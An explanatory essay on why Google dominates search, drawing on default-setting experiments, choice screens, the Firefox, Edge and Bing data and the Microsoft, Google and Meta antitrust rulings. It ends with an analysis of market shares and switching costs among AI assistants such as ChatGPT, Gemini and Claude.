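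*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that could settle much of this, with fifteen groups on phones and desktops. Some iPhone users must pick from a list of five search engines, and others get the same list with Google last or left out. For another group, a small program sets the default to DuckDuckGo. A follow-up some weeks later should show who switches back. The researchers also ask for ratings at each stage, to see whether opinions of the rivals improve with use.

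### Choice screens and contracts in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Regulators have intervened on a larger scale on Android phones. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared Google's share in the countries that intervened with its share elsewhere. They estimate that the interventions reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

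One reason for the difference is that the Russian choice screen appeared in 2017 on all Android phones, while from March 2020 the European one appeared only when someone set up a new phone. Most Europeans kept using their existing phones, with Google as the default.

The rivals also differed, since Russians could choose between Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine that most of them already knew. In Allcott and colleagues' terms, they had little to learn about the alternative. In the American case, Department of Justice lawyers pointed out that Google's share held steady on Russian iPhones and desktop computers, where no choice screen appeared. This is good evidence that the screen caused the change on Android, and the lawyers could also cite a document in which Google called the screen a "key" cause.

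In Europe, few people had heard of some of the options. Google auctioned three places on the choice screen in each country, and the winners paid each time a user picked them. *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) uses an example to show why this rule favoured obscure search engines. Suppose a popular search engine earns $10 per user and would attract 10 percent of people, while an obscure one earns $20 per user and would attract 1 percent. Appearing on the screen is worth $1 to the popular one for each person who sees it, and 20 cents to the obscure one. Since they pay only when someone picks them, the popular one can bid up to $10 and the obscure one up to $20, so the obscure one wins. Google then keeps 99 percent of users instead of 90.

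The 2020 auctions went much as Ostrovsky's reasoning suggests. One search engine won a place in every country and every round, although it had fewer than 50,000 installations worldwide, compared with more than 10 million each for Bing and DuckDuckGo.

The auction for places on the European choice screen was a flaw, but it doesn't seem to explain why the screen had so little effect. In September 2021 Google dropped the auction and listed the five most popular search engines for free. Google's largest rival then appeared on the screen far more reliably, but Decarolis and colleagues found no matching fall in Google's share. This fits the forced-choice result, where people who were shown the alternative still picked Google.

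In September 2018, Turkey's competition authority ruled that Google's contracts with phone makers broke the law. It ordered Google to drop the clauses that made its search engine the default, and banned it from using payments to get the same result. In May 2020 Huawei, one of the largest phone makers, made Yandex the default on its phones in Turkey. The EU had also made Google loosen its contracts, but Google could still pay phone makers there to install its search engine and browser. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that these payments are why the looser contracts changed so little in Europe.

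Turkish phone owners didn't choose Yandex, so the 10 points don't show that they preferred it. The Turkish order may not have been Huawei's only reason for switching. The deal covered phones running Huawei's own mobile services, which it was installing because American trade restrictions had cut its new models off from Google's apps. Huawei later replaced Yandex with its own Petal Search. The Turkish case is good evidence that many people keep whatever default a phone maker gives them, but weaker evidence of what a change in contracts would do by itself.

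### Firefox's three years with Yahoo

In late 2014 Mozilla ended a ten-year partnership with Google and made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States. According to International Business Times, Google's share of American desktop searches fell from 67 to 65.4 percent between November and December, and Yahoo's rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Google's share normally moved by no more than 0.3 points in a month. Google responded with a tweet explaining how Firefox users could change back.

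Both sides of the American case cited Mozilla's switch of the Firefox default from Google to Yahoo. The government's lawyers stressed that about 20 percent of Firefox queries moved to Yahoo immediately, and moved back in 2017 when Mozilla made Google the default again. An internal review at Google found that Google's promotions to Firefox users had "little/no effect". Google's traffic from Firefox fell by 30 percent and its revenue from Firefox by 45 percent, a loss of about half a billion dollars in 2015.

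Mozilla draws the opposite conclusion. It says its users found Yahoo's results poor, and that some switched to Google while others stopped using Firefox. In a court brief, Mozilla (2025) argued that this experience, together with studies of Bing, proved that its users prefer Google. Mozilla has a strong interest in this interpretation, because its income comes largely from Google's payments for the default and it was asking the court not to ban them.

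The two accounts are compatible. If a fifth of queries moved, the majority of Firefox users either went back to Google or had never depended on the default. The minority who stayed with Yahoo would have kept it in 2017 if they had come to like it over those three years. Instead, the shares jumped back as soon as the default returned to Google, which suggests that most of these users were inattentive the whole time.

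The Firefox result is less encouraging for rivals than the paid trial, where many people found that they liked Bing. Yahoo's results by then came from Bing, so some Firefox users saw a version of Bing's results for three years and still gradually went back to Google. But they hadn't agreed to try anything and may never have noticed which search engine they were using, so they probably learned less than people who knew they were in a trial.

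The government's lawyers argued that the evidence from Firefox understates the effect of defaults. They said its users knew more about settings than most people, since they had gone out of their way to install it, and that nearly all of them were on desktop computers. Both points are reasonable, and they imply that Firefox users may also have cared more about result quality than the average person, in which case others would have put up with Yahoo more easily.

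### Bing on Edge

Edge is the one large test in which the default is the weaker search engine, Bing. In Allcott and colleagues' model, adjusted to match American desktop users, about 78 percent of Edge users and barely 1 percent of Chrome users use Bing. In a similar comparison by Justice Department lawyers, Bing's share on Windows, which comes with Edge, was nearly seven times its share on Macs, which come with Safari and Google as the default search engine.

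A Google employee who looked at the Edge figures in 2016 thought they showed either the "tyranny of the default" or "a surprisingly high preference for/loyalty to Bing". Google's interviews with Microsoft users in 2017 support the first explanation. Some users did not realize they were not using Google, and one Bing user said, "Most of the time I use Google, everybody knows that".

But people who keep Edge tend to care less about having Google, because those who do care can install Chrome, and most have. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 66 percent of Bing users named Microsoft's reward points, worth up to $10 a month, as a reason for using it, and 53 percent named the default. If all Edge users had to choose a search engine, the model predicts that Google's share among them would rise from 22 to 34 percent. So about one Edge user in nine uses Bing through inertia, and most of the rest would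 choose it again. The survey probably exaggerates the pull of the rewards, because its participants do small tasks for money.

The default harms that minority considerably. In the model, the loss averaged over all Edge users is about $42 a year each. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, argues from theory that a smaller search engine's default on a single browser can still benefit people overall, because it pushes the leader to show fewer unwanted advertisements everywhere, including to people who use other browsers. In Hovenkamp's model, this benefit disappears if the smaller search engine becomes the default on every browser.

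### Does size make a search engine better?

Google's lead in quality could result from having the most users, since their searches give it more data to learn from. Kandula and colleagues report that in September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), which had ruled against Google's exclusive contracts, ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. How much this would help them depends on how valuable the data are.

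Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate how much its results improve as more people search for a term. They chose 43,991 terms that had not appeared in the records over the previous year and followed each for another year as people searched for it. Comparing common terms with rare ones would have been misleading, because common ones, such as the name of a famous website, are easy to answer. People also click less often as interest in a news story fades, whatever the search engine shows them, so the researchers counted only the change in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

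They found that each time the number of searches for a term doubled, the chance that someone clicked the top result rose by about half a percentage point. Each doubling takes twice as many new searches as the last. Bing has about a ninth of the American desktop market, so getting everybody's searches would amount to only about three doublings of its data. This is why Google's data would raise Bing's click rate by only 1.3 points, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

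Two other teams got similar results. According to Allcott and colleagues, Di He and colleagues found in 2017 that going from 300 to 1,900 searches improved the click rate by about 2 points, compared with the 1.5 implied by the Bing estimates. Schaefer and Sapi found in 2023 that going from 1 search to 5,000 improved it by 3 to 5 points, compared with the 6.1 implied by the Bing estimates. The three sets of figures are close enough that a very large effect of additional searches on the click rate seems unlikely.

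The estimate may miss some of the advantage. More than 38 percent of Bing's searches are for terms people typed fewer than 100 times in a year, and the researchers assume that the pattern they found in new terms also holds for common ones. They also measure quality only by clicks on the top link, but a search engine may use its data to improve other parts of the page. They checked whether searches for one term also improve Bing's results for others, and got much the same answer.

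Even a small improvement in quality from having more users could matter if people reacted strongly to it. In Hovenkamp's model, the share of people that a default moves is σ/(2(t − η)), where σ is how hard it is to switch away from the default, t is how strongly personal tastes tie people to one search engine, and η is how much a search engine improves as it gains users. If t is 1 and σ is 0.1, the default moves 5 percent of people when η is 0 and 25 percent when η is 0.8.

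That would make a minor default decisive, but the evidence for a large η is weak. When Allcott and colleagues added the feedback from data to their simulations, it strengthened the effects of other changes by only about 1 percent. The trial with reversed results also suggests that η is not large. If a 15-point fall in the click rate lowers Bing's market share by 3.4 points, a 1.3-point rise should increase it by about 0.3 points. Even if the true loss was 9 points, the rise would add less than 1 point.

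### What different remedies would do

Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate changes that nobody has tried across the whole American market. They measured users' gains and losses in dollars, based on how much money it took to get people to use the search engine they liked less.

| Simulated change on American desktops | Google's share (percent) | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
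| No change | 88.9 | $0 |
| No switching cost, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8 | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6 | +$0.07 |
| Google shares its search data | 88.9 | +$0.01 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1 | +$0.06 |
| Bing pays each user $10 every two weeks | 51.7 | +$107.36 |

The average loss of $73 falls almost entirely on people who never change a default. The researchers estimate that they make up about a third of users, with a margin of error from 20 to 41 percent. Many of them strongly prefer Google, so they would lose around $245 a year each if Chrome came with Bing. The average depends on how strong that preference is, and the researchers didn't test payments above $25. Allowing for preferences worth up to $50 every two weeks raises the average loss to about $110.

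The model also assumes that these people never change back, which the experiment could not test beyond two months. Google would prompt them to do so, as it did Firefox users. If more of them eventually noticed and changed back, both the harm to users and the gain to Bing would be smaller.

Michael Whinston, an economist for the government, reached a roughly similar figure using companies' own forecasts and past changes of default. He predicted that at least 33 percent of American queries, and 49 percent of those on phones, would leave Google if it lost all the defaults covered by its contracts. Neither estimate measures whether the people who switched would be happier.

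Paying users $10 every two weeks works in the simulation, but it would cost $260 a year per user. It would also invite fake searches, the problem that keeps most free products from paying their users.

The delayed choice screen does best because it lets people try Bing before they choose, without leaving anyone stuck with it. In the simulation, it lowers Google's share by 15 percentage points without making users worse off. It would be hard to put into practice, as the paper acknowledges, because a regulator would have to decide which rival gets the two weeks. The simulation also assumes that people who never agreed to a trial would learn as much from it as those who accepted $10 to take part, which the Firefox episode gives reason to doubt.

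### How much of Google's lead each cause explains

Bing's share of Chrome users, who make up most of the market, can be compared across the simulated changes to separate the causes.

| | With people's present beliefs about Bing | With correct beliefs about Bing |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the default unless they happen to think of changing it | 1.3 percent | 11.8 percent |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 2.7 percent | 18.0 percent |

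Making everyone choose a search engine adds 1.4 percentage points to Bing's share, because most people still believe that Google is much better. Correcting their beliefs adds 10.5 points. Doing both adds 16.7 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, because some people have both reasons for staying with Google and either one alone would keep them there. Across Chrome and Edge, Bing's share goes from 11 to 24 percent.

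Most of Google's lead on desktops therefore comes from quality, broadly defined as whatever people still prefer after two weeks with the alternative. Mistaken beliefs account for a smaller part, which is well above zero but imprecisely estimated. Two weeks may be too short to undo years of habit with Google, and if people need longer to learn, beliefs account for more than the table suggests. Inattention has little effect on Google's share while Google is the default and most people think they want it, but it strongly affects which search engine gains when the default changes, and so how much the default is worth.

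## What courts found about quality and exclusion

Companies pay to be the default because people rarely change their settings, and courts have to decide whether such payments are a fair way to compete. The American test comes from *Grinnell*, a 1966 Supreme Court case that distinguished "willful acquisition or maintenance" of monopoly power from growth through a superior product. Grinnell controlled three companies that together had 87 percent of the market for insurer-approved alarms monitored from a central station. The Court found that it had built this position willfully, by buying rivals, cutting prices where it faced competition, and agreeing with others to divide up territories. In the cases against Microsoft and Google, judges found both growth through a superior product and willful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power.

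### What a trial adds to the evidence

A court can make companies hand over contracts, forecasts and emails that researchers would not otherwise see, and lawyers cross-examine the economists on each side. The 2023 Google search trial lasted nine weeks and produced more than 3,500 exhibits. Forecasts that a company made to plan its own spending are especially useful, because the company needed them to be accurate.

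Internal documents are not always candid, though. Google trained its employees to avoid phrases such as "market share" in writing, and its chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours. Each side also hires economists who support its case.

The legal question is also narrower than the one an economist would ask. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) set out the test in 2001. The government must first show that a monopolist's conduct harmed competition, and not just one competitor. The firm can then offer a legitimate reason, such as that the conduct improved its product. If the reason holds up, the government must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The court finds the firm either liable or not, regardless of how much of its market share the conduct explains.

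### Microsoft and the browser

Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs when the government sued it in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that an *applications barrier to entry* protected this share, meaning the indirect network effect between a system's programs and its customers, which later worked against Windows Phone. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, which at its peak had about 2,500 programs and 10 percent of the market. Windows had over 70,000 programs, and IBM stopped trying to compete with it.

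Microsoft objected that the barrier only reflected Windows' popularity. The D.C. Circuit replied that Microsoft may well have won its position through "superior foresight or quality", but that the case was about how it had kept that position.

Netscape's Navigator browser threatened the barrier because it ran on more than fifteen operating systems and developers could write programs for the browser itself. Those programs would run on any computer with Navigator, so if developers wrote enough of them, customers would no longer need Windows to get the programs they wanted. Navigator was far from able to replace Windows in this way, but Microsoft's executives took the threat seriously.

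The appeals court went through Microsoft's response item by item.

| What Microsoft did | Ruling in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Forbade computer makers to remove Internet Explorer's icon or alter the start-up sequence to promote a rival | Unlawful |
| Left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and mixed its code with that of Windows | Unlawful |
| Gave internet providers such as AOL a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer and restricted Navigator | Unlawful |
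| Threatened to stop making Office for the Mac unless Apple made Internet Explorer the default | Unlawful |
| Misled developers into writing Java programs that ran only on Windows | Unlawful |
| Gave Internet Explorer away and paid internet providers to sign up users | Lawful |
| Built a faster version of Java that was incompatible with the original | Lawful |
| Made Windows open Internet Explorer for some tasks whatever default the user had chosen | Lawful, because the government didn't answer Microsoft's technical reasons |

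The law allowed Microsoft to hurt Netscape by offering a better or cheaper browser. Most of the conduct the court condemned made Navigator harder for users to get or keep and did not improve Internet Explorer.

Jackson also accepted that quality had mattered. Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 to 36 percent. He wrote that this shift might not have happened without Microsoft's improvements to its browser, and that giving the browser away with Windows had also helped. But he found that the shares would have changed much less without Microsoft's other conduct.

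His best evidence came from Microsoft's own figures on internet providers. Where a provider had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser, 94 percent of the browsers it shipped were Internet Explorer, compared with 14 percent at other providers. One would expect this pattern from exclusion, since Navigator did well where the contracts didn't apply. But the gap overstates the effect on use, because customers could download Navigator themselves and providers with no strong view about browsers were probably readier to sign.

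### How little proof of cause the court required

Judge Jackson found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. Microsoft argued that the case therefore had to fail. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that a court may infer that exclusionary conduct helped preserve a monopoly when the conduct "reasonably appears capable" of making a significant contribution to doing so. Navigator only had to be a plausible threat when Microsoft acted against it.

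The court did not require proof that Windows would have lost its dominance if Microsoft had not excluded rivals. Nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed if its rival had not suppressed it early, so requiring that proof would reward monopolists for acting sooner. This is a sensible rule for deterring firms, but it makes a finding of liability weak evidence about why a product is dominant, because Microsoft would have been just as liable even if Windows would have kept 95 percent of the market without the exclusion.

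The appeals court required stronger evidence of causation to break up a company than to find it liable. Jackson had ordered Microsoft split into one firm for Windows and another for its other software. The appeals court threw out the order, partly because he had held no hearing on the remedy and had spoken privately to reporters. It added that breaking up a firm requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. The government stopped seeking a break-up, and the settlement restricted Microsoft's contracts instead.

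### Google: the best search engine and unlawful contracts

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had broken the law, but he accepted much of the quality explanation for its dominance. He wrote that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers, made good business decisions and built "the industry's highest quality search engine". He also accepted that the companies that made Google their default valued its quality. Google's share of American searches grew from about 80 percent in 2009 to almost 90 percent in 2020, when it was nearly 95 percent on phones.

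But Google also paid for its position through contracts that gave browser companies, phone makers and mobile operators a share of its advertising revenue for making it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other spending specific to search. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google's payments supplied about 80 percent of Mozilla's operating budget.

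Google's default-search contracts covered about half of all searches in the United States. Another fifth came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google was the default without paying anyone. Changing the contracts would therefore leave many of Google's defaults in place.

Google argued that any rival could win default positions with a better offer, a defence based on competition *for* the market. Mehta found that no rival realistically could. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated the contract, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would get Apple to switch to Bing. Mehta took this testimony, which Google sees as proof of its quality, as proof that nobody was competing with Google for the contract.

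Both readings are partly true. Apple would not have wanted to give its customers a search engine they disliked. Google could also outbid its rivals because it earned more from each user, as the leader did in the earlier example. Mehta described Google's partners, some of them among the largest companies in the country, as having "nowhere else to turn".

Google's forecasts are harder to reconcile with the idea that users would return to the best product. In 2020 it estimated that if it stopped being Apple's default search engine, it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's phones and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. This effect is much larger than the one Allcott and colleagues found on desktops, and Google made the forecast for its own use. The forecast may still overstate the loss, because a company about to negotiate a contract worth billions has reason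 to plan for the worst.

In another internal study from 2020, Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, because a firm that feared losing its users couldn't do that. Users might also have stayed because Google was still clearly ahead after the change, or because they didn't notice it. In the later experiment, reversing Bing's results barely affected how many people kept using it, so users seem to respond weakly to moderate changes in results whichever search engine they use.

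### The harm to rivals

Mehta found that the contracts harmed competition by closing off a large part of the market, reducing rivals' incentive to invest, and denying them the scale they needed to improve. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined and collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years.

The evidence on scale has weakened since Mehta's ruling, because Allcott and colleagues found that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. If that is right, the data that the contracts kept from rivals was worth less than Mehta thought, at least for improving the links they show. His ruling doesn't depend on scale alone. A rival with a good search engine would still have struggled to reach people, because the contracts covered half of the country's searches.

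Mehta followed the Microsoft decision and did not require the government to show how much of the market Google would have lost without the contracts. He could therefore accept that Google was the best search engine and still find it liable. Google's quality could explain its lead even if the contracts made that lead harder to challenge.

### What Google has to do

Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025. By then AI assistants were competing with Google to answer some of the same questions, and he wrote that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he said judges are not especially suited to do.

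| Issue | What the government wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Default payments | A ban | Google may keep paying, but may not require exclusivity |
| Chrome | A forced sale | Google keeps it |
| Android | A sale if other measures failed | Google keeps it |
| Search data | Broad access for rivals | Qualified competitors get some index data and data on users' searches, but no advertising data |
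| Search results | A long period of supply to rivals | Google must supply results and search advertisements to qualified competitors for up to five years |
| Generative AI | Coverage of Google's AI products | The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app, and AI companies can qualify for the data |

Judge Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome because Google had not used it to impose the unlawful restrictions, and because he thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He worried that banning Google's payments for default placement would harm companies that depend on them, such as Mozilla. A ban could even benefit Google if Apple kept Google as the default without payment because customers preferred it. He also thought that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. In December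 2025 he limited default contracts to one year so that rivals could bid more often.

If the government's main complaint is that people keep the default they are given, banning exclusive deals alone may change little. Apple can now promote other search engines, but it can still make Google the default and earn billions from it. The remedy would work better if new rivals could afford to outbid Google for some default positions, or if phone makers wanted to offer several services side by side.

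The remedies run for six years, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. They took effect on February 3, 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to share any data. The five-member technical committee that advises the court had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, or decided which companies counted as competitors. So there is no evidence yet about how the data affect rivals' quality. Google has since told Mehta that the government's proposals for carrying out the order go beyond what he decided, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

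### The two appeals

Both sides appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the whole judgment. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's argument that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". Google says that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue.

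In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that the contracts were exclusive and had several anticompetitive effects. It also defends the data sharing and the inclusion of some AI products. It spends several pages on *Rambus*, a 2008 decision in which the D.C. Circuit threw out an FTC case against a chip designer that had concealed its patents from a standards group, because the FTC had not shown that the group would otherwise have chosen a different standard. Google can similarly argue that Apple would have chosen it anyway. How the court reconciles *Rambus* with its lenient rule in the Microsoft case could decide how much a superior product protects a monopolist.

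In its own appeal, the government argues that Mehta should have asked whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition before weighing the harm it might do. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court ruling that made the chemical company du Pont sell its stake in General Motors. The Court held that economic hardship can guide the choice only between remedies that would each be effective. According to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), the government wants the appeals court to make the lower court consider harsher remedies. So a government win would not necessarily end the payments.

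Apple, Mozilla, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed briefs as outside parties, and so have Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists who ran the search experiment. The D.C. Circuit had not heard the case by December 5, 2026. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the company in September 2026 to open up the business but refused to break it up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as American enforcers' third failure in three attempts to break up large technology companies.

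### Meta: no monopoly left to explain

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC's evidence included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Judge James Boasberg nevertheless ruled for Meta in November 2025, because the FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly and had not done so.

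The result depended on which products counted as Meta's competitors. The FTC proposed a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. This market included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. If it did, its share was too small for a monopoly.

Boasberg relied heavily on evidence of where people went when they used Meta's apps less. John List, an economist working for Meta, paid people to cut their time on Facebook or Instagram and found that much more of the freed time went to TikTok and YouTube than to Snapchat. Boasberg also considered outages and bans. TikTok and YouTube gained when a fault took Meta's apps offline for several hours in October 2021. Facebook and Instagram gained after India banned TikTok in 2020, and again when TikTok briefly shut down in the United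 States in January 2025.

The outages complement List's experiment because an outage removes everyone from Facebook at once, while the people he paid left one at a time and their friends were still there. Both pointed to the same substitutes. But an outage of a few hours is too short for a group of friends to settle on another network, so it mostly shows what people do with their spare time.

People can switch to a rival for entertainment without regarding it as a substitute for seeing their friends' news. If Facebook had already made itself worse because its users had no good alternative, some would spend time on TikTok even though it was a poor way to keep up with friends. Economists call the mistake of treating such switching as evidence of competition the *cellophane fallacy*, after a 1956 case in which du Pont escaped a monopoly finding because its customers also bought other wrapping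 materials.

Boasberg found that Meta's apps had themselves changed. Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes a similar claim from Meta's appeal brief, that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's. A feed of mostly strangers' videos depends much less on which friends have joined, so the network effect that once protected Facebook is probably weaker now.

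Judge Boasberg's ruling in the Meta case supports the view that a network monopoly can lose its protection when the product's main use changes, as closed messengers did when people moved to phones. It is weak evidence, though, that quality made Facebook dominant. Boasberg found that Meta's apps had improved, but he did not have to decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had kept Meta dominant in the years before TikTok.

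The FTC has appealed to the D.C. Circuit to revive its antitrust case against Meta. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the court not to do so, partly because they dispute the FTC's account of how people use social media. The agency was still pursuing the appeal in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

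## What the market for AI assistants shows so far

Judge Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been for decades. Those companies also compete with one another to provide AI assistants. ChatGPT has led that market since OpenAI released it in November 2022. Rivals have caught up with its technology several times, so we can see how many users moved to them.

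### How large ChatGPT's lead is

ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates each assistant's unique users across its app and website. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent, Google's Gemini 27.7, Anthropic's Claude 10.3, and all others 15.6, according to Europa Press' *Claude de Anthropic y Gemini de Google logran que ChatGPT baje por* (2026). ChatGPT's share had been 65.3 percent in December 2024, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Drops Below 50%* (2026).

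These percentages understate how many people use ChatGPT. Europa Press also reports over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so Sensor Tower seems to add up the users of all the assistants, counting someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude twice. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 30 of them add Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 77 percent even though nobody has stopped using it.

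The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of web and app sessions across six AI assistants in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six AI* (2026). The six don't include Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI. ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to grow again.

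The two results are compatible if ChatGPT's users come back more often. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's summary of its data, reports that they spend about 215 minutes a month on it, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's. Multiplying users by minutes gives ChatGPT about 71 percent of the time people spend on the three assistants.

A third firm, Apptopia, measures app use. It estimates that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in a year (Fortune, 2026), which is close to Sensor Tower's findings. But Apptopia put Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 15.2 percent, and Sensor Tower put it below 5 percent four months later.

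| Measure | Date | ChatGPT (percent) | Gemini (percent) | Claude (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App market share | January 2025 | 69.1 | 14.7 | Not given | Fortune |
| App market share | January 2026 | 45.3 | 25.2 | Not given | Fortune |
| Users, app and web | May 2026 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 10.3 | Europa Press |
| Sessions on six assistants | September 2026 | Over 81 | Under 10 | Under 10 | EconoTimes |

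OpenAI said on September 29, 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the gap between these figures, because a monthly count also includes people who use an app less than once a week. OpenAI's monthly count must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably well above that.

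We also can't combine the companies' user counts with Sensor Tower's. If both measured the same thing accurately, Gemini would have gained 12 million users in the seven months to May 2026 and about 340 million in the next five months. They probably count different things.

How concentrated the market looks also depends on the measure. Antitrust authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Measured by users, the market for AI assistants scores a little over 3,000, about the same as a market split equally among three firms. Measured by sessions, it scores more than 6,600. Web search, where Google has 90.42 percent, scores about 8,200.

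### Which of the familiar forces are at work

AI assistants have almost no direct network effects. Korinek and Vipra (2024) observe in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins. A person can switch to Claude without persuading any friends to do the same, just as they could switch from Google to Bing. So ChatGPT, like Google search, fits the definition of a network monopoly only loosely, however large its market share.

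Assistants could still gain an indirect network effect from the programs and shops that work with them. More than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT appeared in the year after OpenAI let people build them in November 2023, and Korinek and Vipra suggest this may be a first step towards making ChatGPT a platform. Among shops, Walmart and Target work with AI assistants, and Huang reports that assistants now send them more than 1.5 percent of their visits. Amazon gets a smaller share because it limits what the assistants' software can read on its site. An assistant that can't buy from the largest shops is less useful, as Windows Phone was without popular apps.

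Developers had to write new apps for Windows Phone, but an AI agent can often use a shop's existing website. Anthropic also published an open standard for connecting assistants to other programs, the Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025. A company can build one connection and offer it to several assistants, which makes it harder for any one assistant to gain an advantage from having more users.

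Saved memory is a newer kind of switching cost. An assistant that has kept a person's past chats may have a record of their job, their children's ages and how they like a letter to sound. Suppose a user who switches spends an extra minute explaining such things in each of ten conversations a week for nine weeks, or 90 minutes in total. A rival that saves the user five minutes a week makes up for this in 18 weeks, but a user who doubts that the rival is better may never switch. The heaviest users lose the most time, and they are also the most likely to pay for a subscription.

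People can make switching easier by asking the old assistant to write down what it knows about them and pasting the answer into the new one. That moves the facts but not the old conversations, which some people go back and search. Switching assistants is like moving from Hotmail to Gmail, except that nobody else needs to learn a new address.

The best evidence on how strongly people are tied to ChatGPT comes from March 2026. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about three times their usual level, according to Huang. Many who left appeared to switch to Claude, whose maker had declined to work with the department. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT has led every day since, but by much less than before.

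Saved history didn't keep those users, but they may have had the least history to lose. Deleting an app also doesn't normally delete the account, so they could return to their old chats. And they left over a political dispute, as many people had left Twitter for Bluesky, so we can't infer much from the episode about how many would leave for a slightly better product.

### Using several assistants at once

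Multi-homing is easy, because the main assistants all have free versions and a person can ask two of them the same question. eMarketer's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that people with the ChatGPT app are 2.37 times as likely as the general population to use Claude. Much of that may be because people who like one AI product try others. Claude's website received 3.2 percent of the traffic leaving ChatGPT's site in the latest month, up from an average of 2.1 percent over six months. That small share made it the fifth most common destination.

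Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to several AI assistants, because someone who splits their use between two still pays both fees in full. Multi-homing, or using several assistants, should therefore be more common among free users, while subscribers should tend to choose one.

### Data, training costs and AI that helps build AI

An assistant with more users has more conversations to learn from. Korinek and Vipra think this matters, but say such data are not the main source of improvement in the models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favour firms that are behind, if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last. The search engine results are consistent with this, since Google's far larger dataset would have improved Bing only slightly.

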